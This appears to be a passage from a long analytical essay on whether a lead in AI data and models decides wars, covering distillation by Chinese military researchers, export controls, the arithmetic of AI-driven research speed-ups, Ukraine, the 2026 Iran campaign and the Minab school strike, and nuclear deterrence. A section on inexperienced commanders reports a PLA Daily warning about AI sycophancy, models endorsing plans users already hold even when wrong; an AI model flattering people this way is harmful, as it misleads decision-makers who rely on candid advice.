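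where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the student model gave to word i after reading the question and the words before it. This is the same measure of error as for the tank detector, with the stronger model's answers in place of an annotator's labels. If the answers include reasoning steps, the student can learn some of the method as well as the result.

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers widely use distillation, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers in Unit 96941, which handles military intelligence and cyber warfare in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered foreign models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside military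 networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training examples for a model that monitors social media.

Neither example involved copying a frontier model. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, three years before the paper, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model of its generation. In two more cases, researchers at the National University of Defence Technology shrank vision models to fit on drones, and researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran such models on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. Engineers often use distillation to compress their own models, so these two cases need not involve an American model. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, analysed over 60 of the papers and goes further, saying that military scientists are systematically capturing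 the reasoning of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. Published papers are also weak evidence of what the PLA does in secret.

A model trained by distillation, meaning on another model's answers, may be weakest at the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's failures with exploits. This would make sense, because American companies block many requests for exploits, and a distilled model cannot learn from answers it never receives. Moonshot denies using distillation for K3, and the Chinese government says American companies do similar things.

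A thief who stole the weights would get the whole model at once. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each take up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second office connection in under 15 minutes. The thief would need a data centre to run many copies, so the gap in computing power would still matter. The stolen model would also stop improving unless the thief could develop it further, while its owner would continue to build new versions.

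### Export controls and withheld models

The strongest reason to expect the lead to last is the American restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's systems to improve a lot by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia's, because the controls limit Huawei's most important ways to expand. One bottleneck is the fast memory beside each AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

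The controls depend on political decisions, which can change quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. China's government has helped to prevent such sales, because a company that obeyed both American rules and Beijing's instructions could not use the chips anywhere. American rules require Chinese buyers to use H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

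In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted at the same time against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. It is too early to tell how much the new measures contributed to that change, because the models now in use were trained before them.

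In October, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through a website or app, and would exempt technology that is already public. They might eventually deprive Russian developers of future Qwen models, but they would not improve China's position against the United States, which already has better models.

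Companies can also protect a lead by not releasing a model. Outsiders cannot distil a model without seeing its outputs, and the laboratories' internal models, including the one behind the lattice results, are ahead of those in the public rankings. But a withheld model helps an army only if the company shares it. Hegseth's memo asks for frontier models within 30 days of public release, which gives foreign developers up to a month to study their outputs before the military gets them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also concerns whether a company must let the military use its models as it likes.

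### Could a lead of months become decisive?

Some people in the AI industry expect even a lead of seven months to become permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) reconstructs their argument that once AI systems do most AI research, progress will no longer have to wait for human researchers. Better AI would then build still better AI, faster each time, and a rival that started slightly later could never catch up. Anthropic predicted in an investor presentation that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that superintelligence could defeat even nuclear deterrents.

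The argument does not need the lag in months to grow. Let f(t) be the leader's ability at time t, and suppose the rival follows the same path L months later. The gap in ability is

f(t) − f(t − L) ≈ L · f′(t),

where f′(t) is the speed of progress. If the speed rises tenfold, so does the gap, even though the rival is no more months behind than before. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so a seven-month lag is worth about 8 points, roughly the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At ten times the speed, the same seven months would be worth 82 points, or ten such steps.

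A tenfold speed-up is a lot to ask. If AI does a share a of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − a).

The share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, according to Huxiu. By this formula, that would make research at most 1.35 times faster. Making it ten times faster would require a share of 90 per cent, which is why the last tasks that need humans matter so much. The true speed-up could be higher, because the formula leaves out the help that AI gives people with the remaining work.

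Some evidence from 2026 does point to faster progress. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November, it found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. Amadori and colleagues had cited METR's earlier figure of seven months. For hacking tasks, UK AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 in February 2026, and newer models have since improved faster than that.

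However, progress could speed up because companies spend more, even without AI systems doing AI research. Progress on Epoch AI's index has followed a straight line since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Those models brought a faster pace than the 6 points a year of models without this method. But the method spread quickly, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months after the first ones appeared.

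The evidence from inside the laboratories on whether AI speeds up its own development is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of the code changes. A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The help may have grown during the autumn, or the two statements may use different standards.

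Epoch AI tested the crucial skill more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15 per cent and 2 per cent of its improvement, respectively. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

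If a small lead already compounded, one American company should also be pulling ahead of the others. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share the top ten places in the December ranking. The 2026 evidence therefore does not show a runaway lead, though it cannot rule one out for later models. Those who expect one can reply that, as the formula 1/(1 − a) suggests, compounding would be weak until AI did nearly all the research and would then appear suddenly.

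METR's doubling time also gives a way to turn months into a gap in ability. If task length doubles every d months, a lag of L months leaves the leader ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

With a doubling time (d) of 3.6 months and a lag of 7.2 months, the leader's models can manage tasks four times (2²) as long as the rival's. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so the rival's would manage tasks of up to about seven hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, the same lag would produce only about a twofold gap.

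Being able to handle tasks four times as long does not make the leading model four times as good at everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's odds of success fall by a factor of 1.8 each time the task doubles in length.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Leader succeeds | Rival succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 83% |
| 7 hours | 76% | 49% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 24% |

Both models could usually handle an hour's work on intelligence reports, but the leading model would be far more useful for a long search for software flaws. The effect on a battle depends on what is holding the army back. If a brigade is short of lorries, a model with a fourfold lead may find it a better route but won't fix the shortage.

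## Whether better data and models decide wars

The fourth premise is that an advantage in data and models leads to victory. A prediction such as "there is a tank under those trees" harms the enemy only if someone believes it and decides the tank is worth attacking, and a crew within reach with a suitable weapon strikes before the tank moves.

### What has to follow a good prediction

Suppose drones are watching an area with 100 enemy tanks, and each step has the made-up success rate below.

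| Step | Success rate | Tanks remaining in the process |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds the tank | 70% | 70 |
| The staff believe the report and decide to attack | 80% | 56 |
| A crew with a suitable weapon is within reach | 50% | 28 |
| The weapon arrives before the tank moves | 60% | 17 |
| The weapon destroys the tank | 50% | 8 |

A perfect detector would raise the total from 8 tanks to 12. With the old detector and a weapon within reach of 90 per cent of the tanks, the total would be 15.

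AI can also help with later steps. Onboard guidance improves the last one, and the network Ukraine is planning would help choose the crew. But the enemy can lower any of these rates, sometimes just by moving its tanks every half hour. The table also ends with destroyed tanks, and an army can destroy many tanks without winning if its government has chosen an aim that destroying them cannot achieve.

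### The case for analytic superiority

Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, give the optimistic case. Their concept of "analytic superiority" includes using one's own data and models well and disrupting the enemy's.

One of their examples is British air defence in the Second World War. Radar showed controllers where German bombers were, but they had to send fighters to where the bombers would be. A simple rule called the "Tizzy angle" let controllers plot an interception course several minutes faster. It raised the interception rate to about 90 per cent when they knew the bombers' altitude. Britain already had the fighters, pilots and radios to act on the prediction. The Germans later switched to bombing at night, when fighters without their own radar rarely found the bombers.

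The second example is an NSA system in Iraq in 2007, which combined intercepted signals, satellite images and reports from raids to help protect troops from roadside bombs. With it, information reached soldiers in hours or minutes instead of days or weeks. That was surely valuable, but it did not decide the war. American troops left Iraq in 2011 and were back by 2014 to fight Islamic State.

Goldman and Grossman think a good enough model that has been deployed is more useful than a better one still in a laboratory. They note that small, specialised models found some of the same serious software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Projects often fail because the data are poor, the model never leaves the laboratory, or nobody trains the staff to use it. Armies are especially prone to these failures because separate organisations usually run the computers, build the models and conduct the operations.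 Goldman and Grossman criticise Hegseth's January memo for pursuing the latest frontier models without a strategy for deciding which uses matter most.

This is good advice, but weaker as evidence that a lead wins wars. They define analytic superiority partly by the advantage it produces, so one could always say a losing army never had it. To test the idea, somebody would have to measure both sides' data, models and organisation before the fighting and then see who won.

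### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) are more sceptical in *Prediction and Judgment*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means working out the best way to act given one's goals and values. They describe AI as a cheaper and faster form of statistical prediction. Cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, much as cheaper cars make good roads more valuable, but an army at war may lack both.

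A decision about a single building shows the difference between prediction and judgment. Let p be the probability that it is an arms depot rather than a school, B the benefit of destroying a depot, and C the harm of hitting a school. A strike is worthwhile only if

p · B > (1 − p) · C, or p > C / (B + C).

If C is 49 times B, the commander needs to be at least 98 per cent sure. A model can estimate p, but somebody has to decide how large B and C are. The same depot may be worth a lot in a war to stop an invasion and very little in one meant to get a government to negotiate.

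Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, because they will need more people to manage data and make judgments. They think enemies will then attack the data and the judgment, and that the result will be uncertainty, friction and controversy rather than "decisive shifts in military power" (abstract, quoted in Mind Matters' *Study*, 2022).

Their article predates the use of large language models in command posts. These models now rank targets and draft plans, which involves some judgment. A developer could also train one to weigh benefits and harms the way past commanders did. Machine prediction is therefore harder to separate from human judgment than it was in 2022. But someone still has to decide a war's aims, and past decisions are a poor guide to those in a new war.

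More data may not reveal what an enemy intends either. *The Illusion of Transparency* uses Ukraine's 2024 attack on Russia's Kursk region as its main example. Russian sensors could detect the Ukrainian forces, but Russian commanders misunderstood their purpose. Ukraine seized territory and tied down Russian troops for months, and about 12,000 North Korean soldiers joined the fighting on Russia's side.

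Bayes' rule explains how an army can have plenty of images and still be surprised:

odds of an attack after the images = odds before × P(images | attack) / P(images | defence).

If a brigade preparing to attack looks exactly like one preparing to defend, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. Ten thousand more pictures of the same brigade would not change them. An intercepted order to attack could change the odds, because such an order is far more likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't.

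Kursk is only one case, and it doesn't show that a better system would also have missed the signs. *The Illusion of Transparency* itself predicts that AI will help commanders understand an enemy's intentions if it can compare past behaviour with recent actions quickly enough.

### Can AI make up for inexperienced commanders?

If judgment becomes more valuable, an army with inexperienced commanders should gain less from AI. This matters in China, where the defence ministry announced investigations on 24 January 2026 of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members of the Central Military Commission with substantial operational experience. The commission, which runs the armed forces, now consists of Xi Jinping and a career discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim (2026) argues in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi distrusts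 his generals and hopes that machines will compensate for them.

The newspaper PLA Daily has repeatedly argued that machines cannot replace commanders, because AI may sort data and draft options but only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number affirming the human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so relative to that coverage, the newspaper affirmed human authority about as often in 2025 as in 2018.

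PLA Daily prints only what the institution authorises, so its articles don't show what officers privately think. The case for relying on machines appears mostly in Xi's actions, which have other possible explanations. He may have removed the generals for corruption or disloyalty, and the PLA would probably be adopting AI anyway, as the American military is.

In June 2026 PLA Daily warned that AI models tend to endorse what the user already believes, even when it is plainly wrong (Liu, 2026, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Suppose a model approves 95 per cent of good plans and 80 per cent of bad ones. If half of an inexperienced general's plans are good, the model's approval raises the chance that a plan is good only from 50 to 54 per cent. A stricter adviser that approved 90 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones would raise it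 to 82 per cent. Flattery does the most damage to inexperienced commanders, because an experienced general might notice the flaws in a bad plan without help.

AI could plausibly help an inexperienced military staff with routine work such as fuel and transport schedules, but there is little reason yet to think it can replace experience in deciding where to attack or when to stop. In some civilian jobs, such as customer support, AI advice has helped beginners most, which suggests it could also help new commanders. But a support worker handles many similar cases a day and finds out within minutes whether the advice worked, while a general may plan one major landing in a lifetime.

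### Ukraine: an advantage that both sides keep losing

The two armies fighting in Ukraine have similar tools. AI has changed how Ukraine fights. Its military information used to be spread across dozens of systems that often could not share it quickly, so commanders sometimes had to wait hours or days before acting. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's software now combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors into a picture of part of the front in near real time. Other software finds vehicles in drone video, and onboard guidance may have made strikes several times as likely to succeed.

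Neither side has turned such gains into a decisive result, partly because each keeps finding answers to the other's advances. Goldman and Grossman describe how Ukraine got around Russian jamming in 2024 with drones that followed a chosen target by themselves. In 2025 Russia regained an advantage with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable required neither a combat archive nor an advanced model. An army can therefore lose the benefit of a lead in AI even if its enemy does not catch up in AI.

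Numbers are another reason. Russia has more than three times Ukraine's population. In a simple model of attrition by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy shooters and to how effective each of them is. A side's fighting strength is then

S = e · N²,

where N is the number of shooters and e their effectiveness. If Russia had 1.5 times as many drone crews, each Ukrainian crew would have to be 2.25 times as effective for the two sides to be equal. A threefold gain in effectiveness would make up for an enemy with √3, or about 1.7, times as many crews.

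This formula applies to a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone, so it exaggerates the effect of numbers along a 1,200-kilometre front. But it does show that if both sides adopt the same tools and become three times as effective, the balance between them stays the same and both lose people three times as fast.

Better detection also tends to help defenders, because attackers have to leave cover and move. An army that can spot every vehicle on a road can stop an assault, but its own assaults are just as exposed if the enemy can do the same. Attackers can still achieve surprise where the defence is thin, as Ukraine did in Kursk. Ukraine did not turn that success into victory, and Russia later retook most of the territory.

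The war is a limited test of AI, since people still flew most of the drones in July 2026. A network like the one Tsvok plans might have a larger effect. So far the evidence fits his forecast that a better system gains the advantage, but the advantages have been too brief and too local to end the war.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The American war with Iran is a test case with a much bigger lead in data and models. The United States and Israel launched Operation Epic Fury on 28 February 2026, and within 24 hours they had struck more than 1,000 targets and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* puts the American total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

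The Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources, suggested targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, and Claude helped process the information. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, said that AI cut processes that had taken hours or days to seconds, but that humans made the final decisions on what to strike (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

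AI's share in choosing the targets is less clear than the speed suggests. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets and took fixed sites from lists that people had compiled over decades. Many of the targets Maven "suggested" may therefore have been existing entries that it ranked.

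The pace also fell after the first day. If the total reached 13,000 on day 38, the United States struck an average of about 320 targets a day from the second day on. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the total reached 13,000 after a month, which would make the average about 410 a day. Maven presumably did not become slower, so something else probably limited the pace, such as the number of aircraft, weapons or worthwhile targets.

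One of the clearest benefits was faster threat warnings for aircrews, which are unrelated to choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credits AI with cutting the time it takes a warning to reach the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to the Washington Institute. An aircraft flying at 500 km/h covers more than 160 kilometres in 20 minutes, but only about 400 metres in three seconds. A warning that used to arrive after the aircraft had passed a missile battery could now arrive in time for the crew to avoid it.

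### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The school had once been part of a naval base, and the targeting data still listed it as a military site. Satellite images show that it had been walled off since 2015 and had its own entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible by 2017.

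An analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and its automated replacement is years late. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote to Hegseth in July that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target.

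Commanders also had more general warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the targeting software contained alerts about information that was years out of date. Three sources told CNN that the military ignored the alerts for "expediency". These accounts are compatible because the note about the school never reached the commanders, while the alerts warned them that some of their information was old.

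The imagery used for the strike was reportedly seven years old. A picture from 2019 should have shown the walls and the play area, so old imagery alone doesn't explain the mistake. Catching the mistake required someone to compare the picture with an earlier one or check what the building was. A search of Iranian business listings would have turned up the school.

Sources disagree on AI's part in the strike. Former officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti in March that human analysts, not AI, were to blame. According to Vedomosti's *Bloomberg: в США выявили цепочку ошибок* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the causes found by the Pentagon's internal investigation included excessive trust in AI and outdated intelligence and satellite images. The Pentagon had not released its findings as of late November. Most likely, people created the false entry, failed to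 correct it, and then relied on a fast system for work that should have included another check.

Speed makes this kind of error more dangerous. If a share h of sites changes use each year, the share of entries that are wrong after n years without an update is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h is half a per cent and n is seven, about 3.4 per cent of the targets are wrong. An air force that needs a day to discover its first mistake and learn from it will hit about two wrong sites in that time if it strikes 50 targets a day, and about 34 if it strikes 1,000. Most of these would probably be empty depots rather than schools.

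The checks would not have taken much staff time. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working one eight-hour shift. Finding enough people with the right skills may have been harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He had also warned since the project's early days that supplying a model with current, accurate data was the biggest challenge.

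Minab closely fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, because easier prediction made bad data and hurried judgment more harmful. It also supports Goldman and Grossman's, since better links between databases could have carried the analyst's note to the people choosing targets. More AI could also have helped, for example by comparing each target with public maps. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

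### What the campaign achieved

Admiral Cooper says the United States met its military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict* (LaPorta) reports that the Pentagon dates the end of Operation Epic Fury to 5 May. But the fighting continued under other names. In September, *U.S. Has Suffered More Casualties In Iran* (Turse, 2026) reported that American casualties had kept rising since the operation officially ended.

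The first day's strikes killed Khamenei, Iran's head of state, which is about as much as targeting can achieve. But his son now leads the country, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz, which it had effectively closed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

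The claim that better data and models decide wars should be easiest to confirm in a war like this one, because the United States had better models than Iran, far more computing power, and an overwhelming lead in aircraft and missiles. If these advantages together did not produce a decisive result, a lead in data and models alone is unlikely to produce one against a stronger country. However, the war might have gone worse for the United States without AI, and bombing alone has rarely brought down a government, with or without AI.

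By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was evidently firing from launchers that the Americans had not found. Better detection would presumably allow them to destroy more launchers, but a few surviving launch crews may be enough to keep most tankers out of the strait. If Iran had 200 crews and the Americans eliminated 95 per cent, ten would remain.

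## Nuclear deterrence as a limit on dominance

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States could bomb it for months without putting an American city at risk. Russia and China could destroy many American cities within an hour. The argument for dominance therefore needs its fifth premise, that a lead in data and models works even against a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Why a weaker state can refuse

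Suppose a state that is ahead in aircraft, money, data and models demands a province from a nuclear-armed rival. The rival can refuse even if it would lose a war, because the stronger state would have to accept nuclear strikes on its cities. Deterrence depends more on how many of the rival's warheads would survive a surprise attack than on how many it owns.

In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani asked whether AI could change this. Winter-Levy also co-wrote the paper on Ukraine's data as leverage, and Lalwani is a former White House technology official. They explained their reasoning at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy says that disputes between nuclear powers depend on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of escalation. By his count,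 the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters Moscow considers vital.

This protection has limits. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not stop Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, from occupying part of the Kursk region for months. But a nuclear threat is most believable when the state's survival is at stake, as it would be if a rival became dominant.

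A stronger state could try to destroy the arsenal first. Let s be the chance that its strike destroys every weapon, V the value of the victory, and D the damage from retaliation if some weapons survive. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, an attack is worthwhile only if

s · V > (1 − s) · D, or V > D · (1 − s) / s.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a version of this condition. If s is 0.5, the victory has to be worth more than the damage, D. If s is 0.9, it has to be worth more than a ninth of D, and if s is 0.99, more than about a hundredth. If D is the loss of several cities, few political aims are worth even a ninth of it. So AI would threaten deterrence only if it made a nearly perfect strike possible.

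Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways an attacker could overcome nuclear deterrence. It could find and destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons, intercept the missiles that survive its attack, or disable the networks that carry the order to fire.

### Silos are already vulnerable

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Adversaries know where missile silos are, so the silos rely on concrete and steel for protection. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief that Lieber and Press wrote from their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

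One such warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. If failures are independent, two aimed at each would leave about two intact, with a 13 per cent chance of leaving none. Using two warheads per silo used to be impractical because the explosion of one that missed could wreck the next. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that better accuracy removes this problem.

The improvement came from better guidance and navigation, without combat archives or frontier models. The defender can also fire its silo missiles as soon as it detects an attack. That leaves it at most half an hour to decide, and less if the attacker launches from a nearby submarine. For these reasons, states that worry about a first strike also put weapons where an enemy has to look for them.

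### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American sensors could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, which is near Okinawa and about 250 kilometres wide.

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
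| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

A missile submarine on patrol has good reason to move slowly. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. An underwater drone that can detect submarines by sound within five kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so an enemy would need about 250,000 drones to cover 20 million square kilometres at once.

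AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up a submarine's wake. To train such a system, a navy needs recordings of the rival's submarines and of everything that sounds like them, such as ships, whales and storms. Ukraine's archive contains no such recordings, and no navy has hunted missile submarines in a nuclear war, so the recordings have to come from following submarines in peacetime. Distribution shift is severe here too, because background noise changes with place and time. Stefanick reports that noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and that noise in the Barents Sea has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in sound power.

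China is building a sensor network that could collect such data. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) describes five layers reaching from the seabed to space.

The defender can respond cheaply. A loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine in a loop makes a decent decoy, especially in shallow water, which filters out the high frequencies that would give it away. Russia is developing an underwater drone, the Surrogat-B, that imitates a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 kilometres. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in "bastions", seas near home that their ships, aircraft and sensors protect. An American attack submarine that enters a bastion is both hunter and prey. If it finds its target at an average rate b, and the defender's sensors find it at a rate a, the chance that the defender succeeds first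 is

a / (a + b).

A defender with enough sensors to make a three times b wins this contest 75 per cent of the time. Those sensors are much easier to install and repair near home than to scatter through a rival's waters.

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez reaches a similar conclusion in the most recent assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026). Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually.

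Other writers are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?* that hiding a submarine may become an "insuperable" task by the 2050s. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* says AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and follow American submarines. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) proposes using large constellations of radar satellites to spot wakes, lasers that can detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to track it. Stefanick, however, knows of no demonstrated space sensor that detects submarines well enough, often enough and with few enough false alarms.

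### Ten submarines

In September 2025 Chinese researchers reported simulations in which their AI system let only one submarine in twenty escape, according to Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines*. Even if the system worked that well at sea, an attacker would have to find the whole fleet. If a country has ten submarines on patrol, and the attacker finds and destroys each one independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is

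1 − p¹⁰.

If p, the chance of destroying each submarine, is the Chinese figure of 0.95, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten survives. One survivor could be enough to deter the attack, since a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a p of 0.999.

The outcomes may not be independent, though, which can help either side. The table shows the chance that at least one submarine survives, first if the attacker always finds either the whole fleet or none of it, then if the outcomes are independent, and finally if the misses are spread as widely as possible.

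| p for each submarine | All or none | Independent | Misses spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 10% | 10% |

A weakness shared by the submarines pushes the result towards the first column. If the attacker has broken the code that carries patrol orders, or if the submarines all have the same noisy pump, the attacker may find all ten. A shared failure on the attacker's side has the same effect on the percentages. Suppose a detection model works against the whole fleet 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails against the same decoy all ten times. The attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of complete success, but if the model fails, the attacker faces ten submarines instead of one or two.

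Limited resources, by contrast, lower the attacker's chance of destroying every submarine. If the attacker has nine hunting groups for ten submarines, and each group always destroys its target, p is 0.9 but one submarine always escapes. The first explosion may also warn the rest of the fleet.

Whether the sensors fail independently also matters. Two sensors that each find a submarine 90 per cent of the time will together find it 99 per cent of the time if their failures are unrelated. If they always fail together, for example because the same storms blind both, the combined rate stays at 90 per cent.

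Even if p is 0.99 and outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 90 per cent chance of destroying the fleet. By the earlier condition, the victory would still have to be worth more than a ninth of the damage from retaliation. A leader would also have to trust the estimate of 0.99, which nobody could have tested on a real fleet.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that can move between tunnels, forests and bridges. Finding these trucks is closer to what Ukraine's vision models do. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and parades in Beijing provide clear pictures of the Chinese launchers.

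An attacker needs fresh data most of all. A truck that drives at 60 km/h could be anywhere within 10 kilometres ten minutes after the last sighting, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is nine times as large. If one nuclear warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, covering the smaller area takes about 11 warheads and the larger one about 100. Roads narrow the search, but the effect of delay is similar. A defender can make the area four times as large without AI by doubling the speed of its trucks.

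Defenders can also hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. Thomas MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, found that cheap or existing countermeasures work against space-based radar, so the radar is unlikely to make mobile missiles much easier to destroy. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald adds that other studies don't account for how well a careful operator could hide the missiles.

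Lieber and Press are more worried about mobile launchers, but their main example is North Korea, which has a small road network. As Ludvik notes, they admit in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. The war with Iran also supports the sceptics, because American forces did not find all the launchers there, even though Iran is far smaller than Russia or China.

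### Intercepting missiles

A first strike would not have to destroy as many missiles if a defence could stop the ones that survived. That defence would have less than half an hour to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

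If one submarine fires 200 warheads and the defence stops 95 per cent of them, ten get through. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 200, the defence would need about a 99.95 per cent chance of stopping each one.

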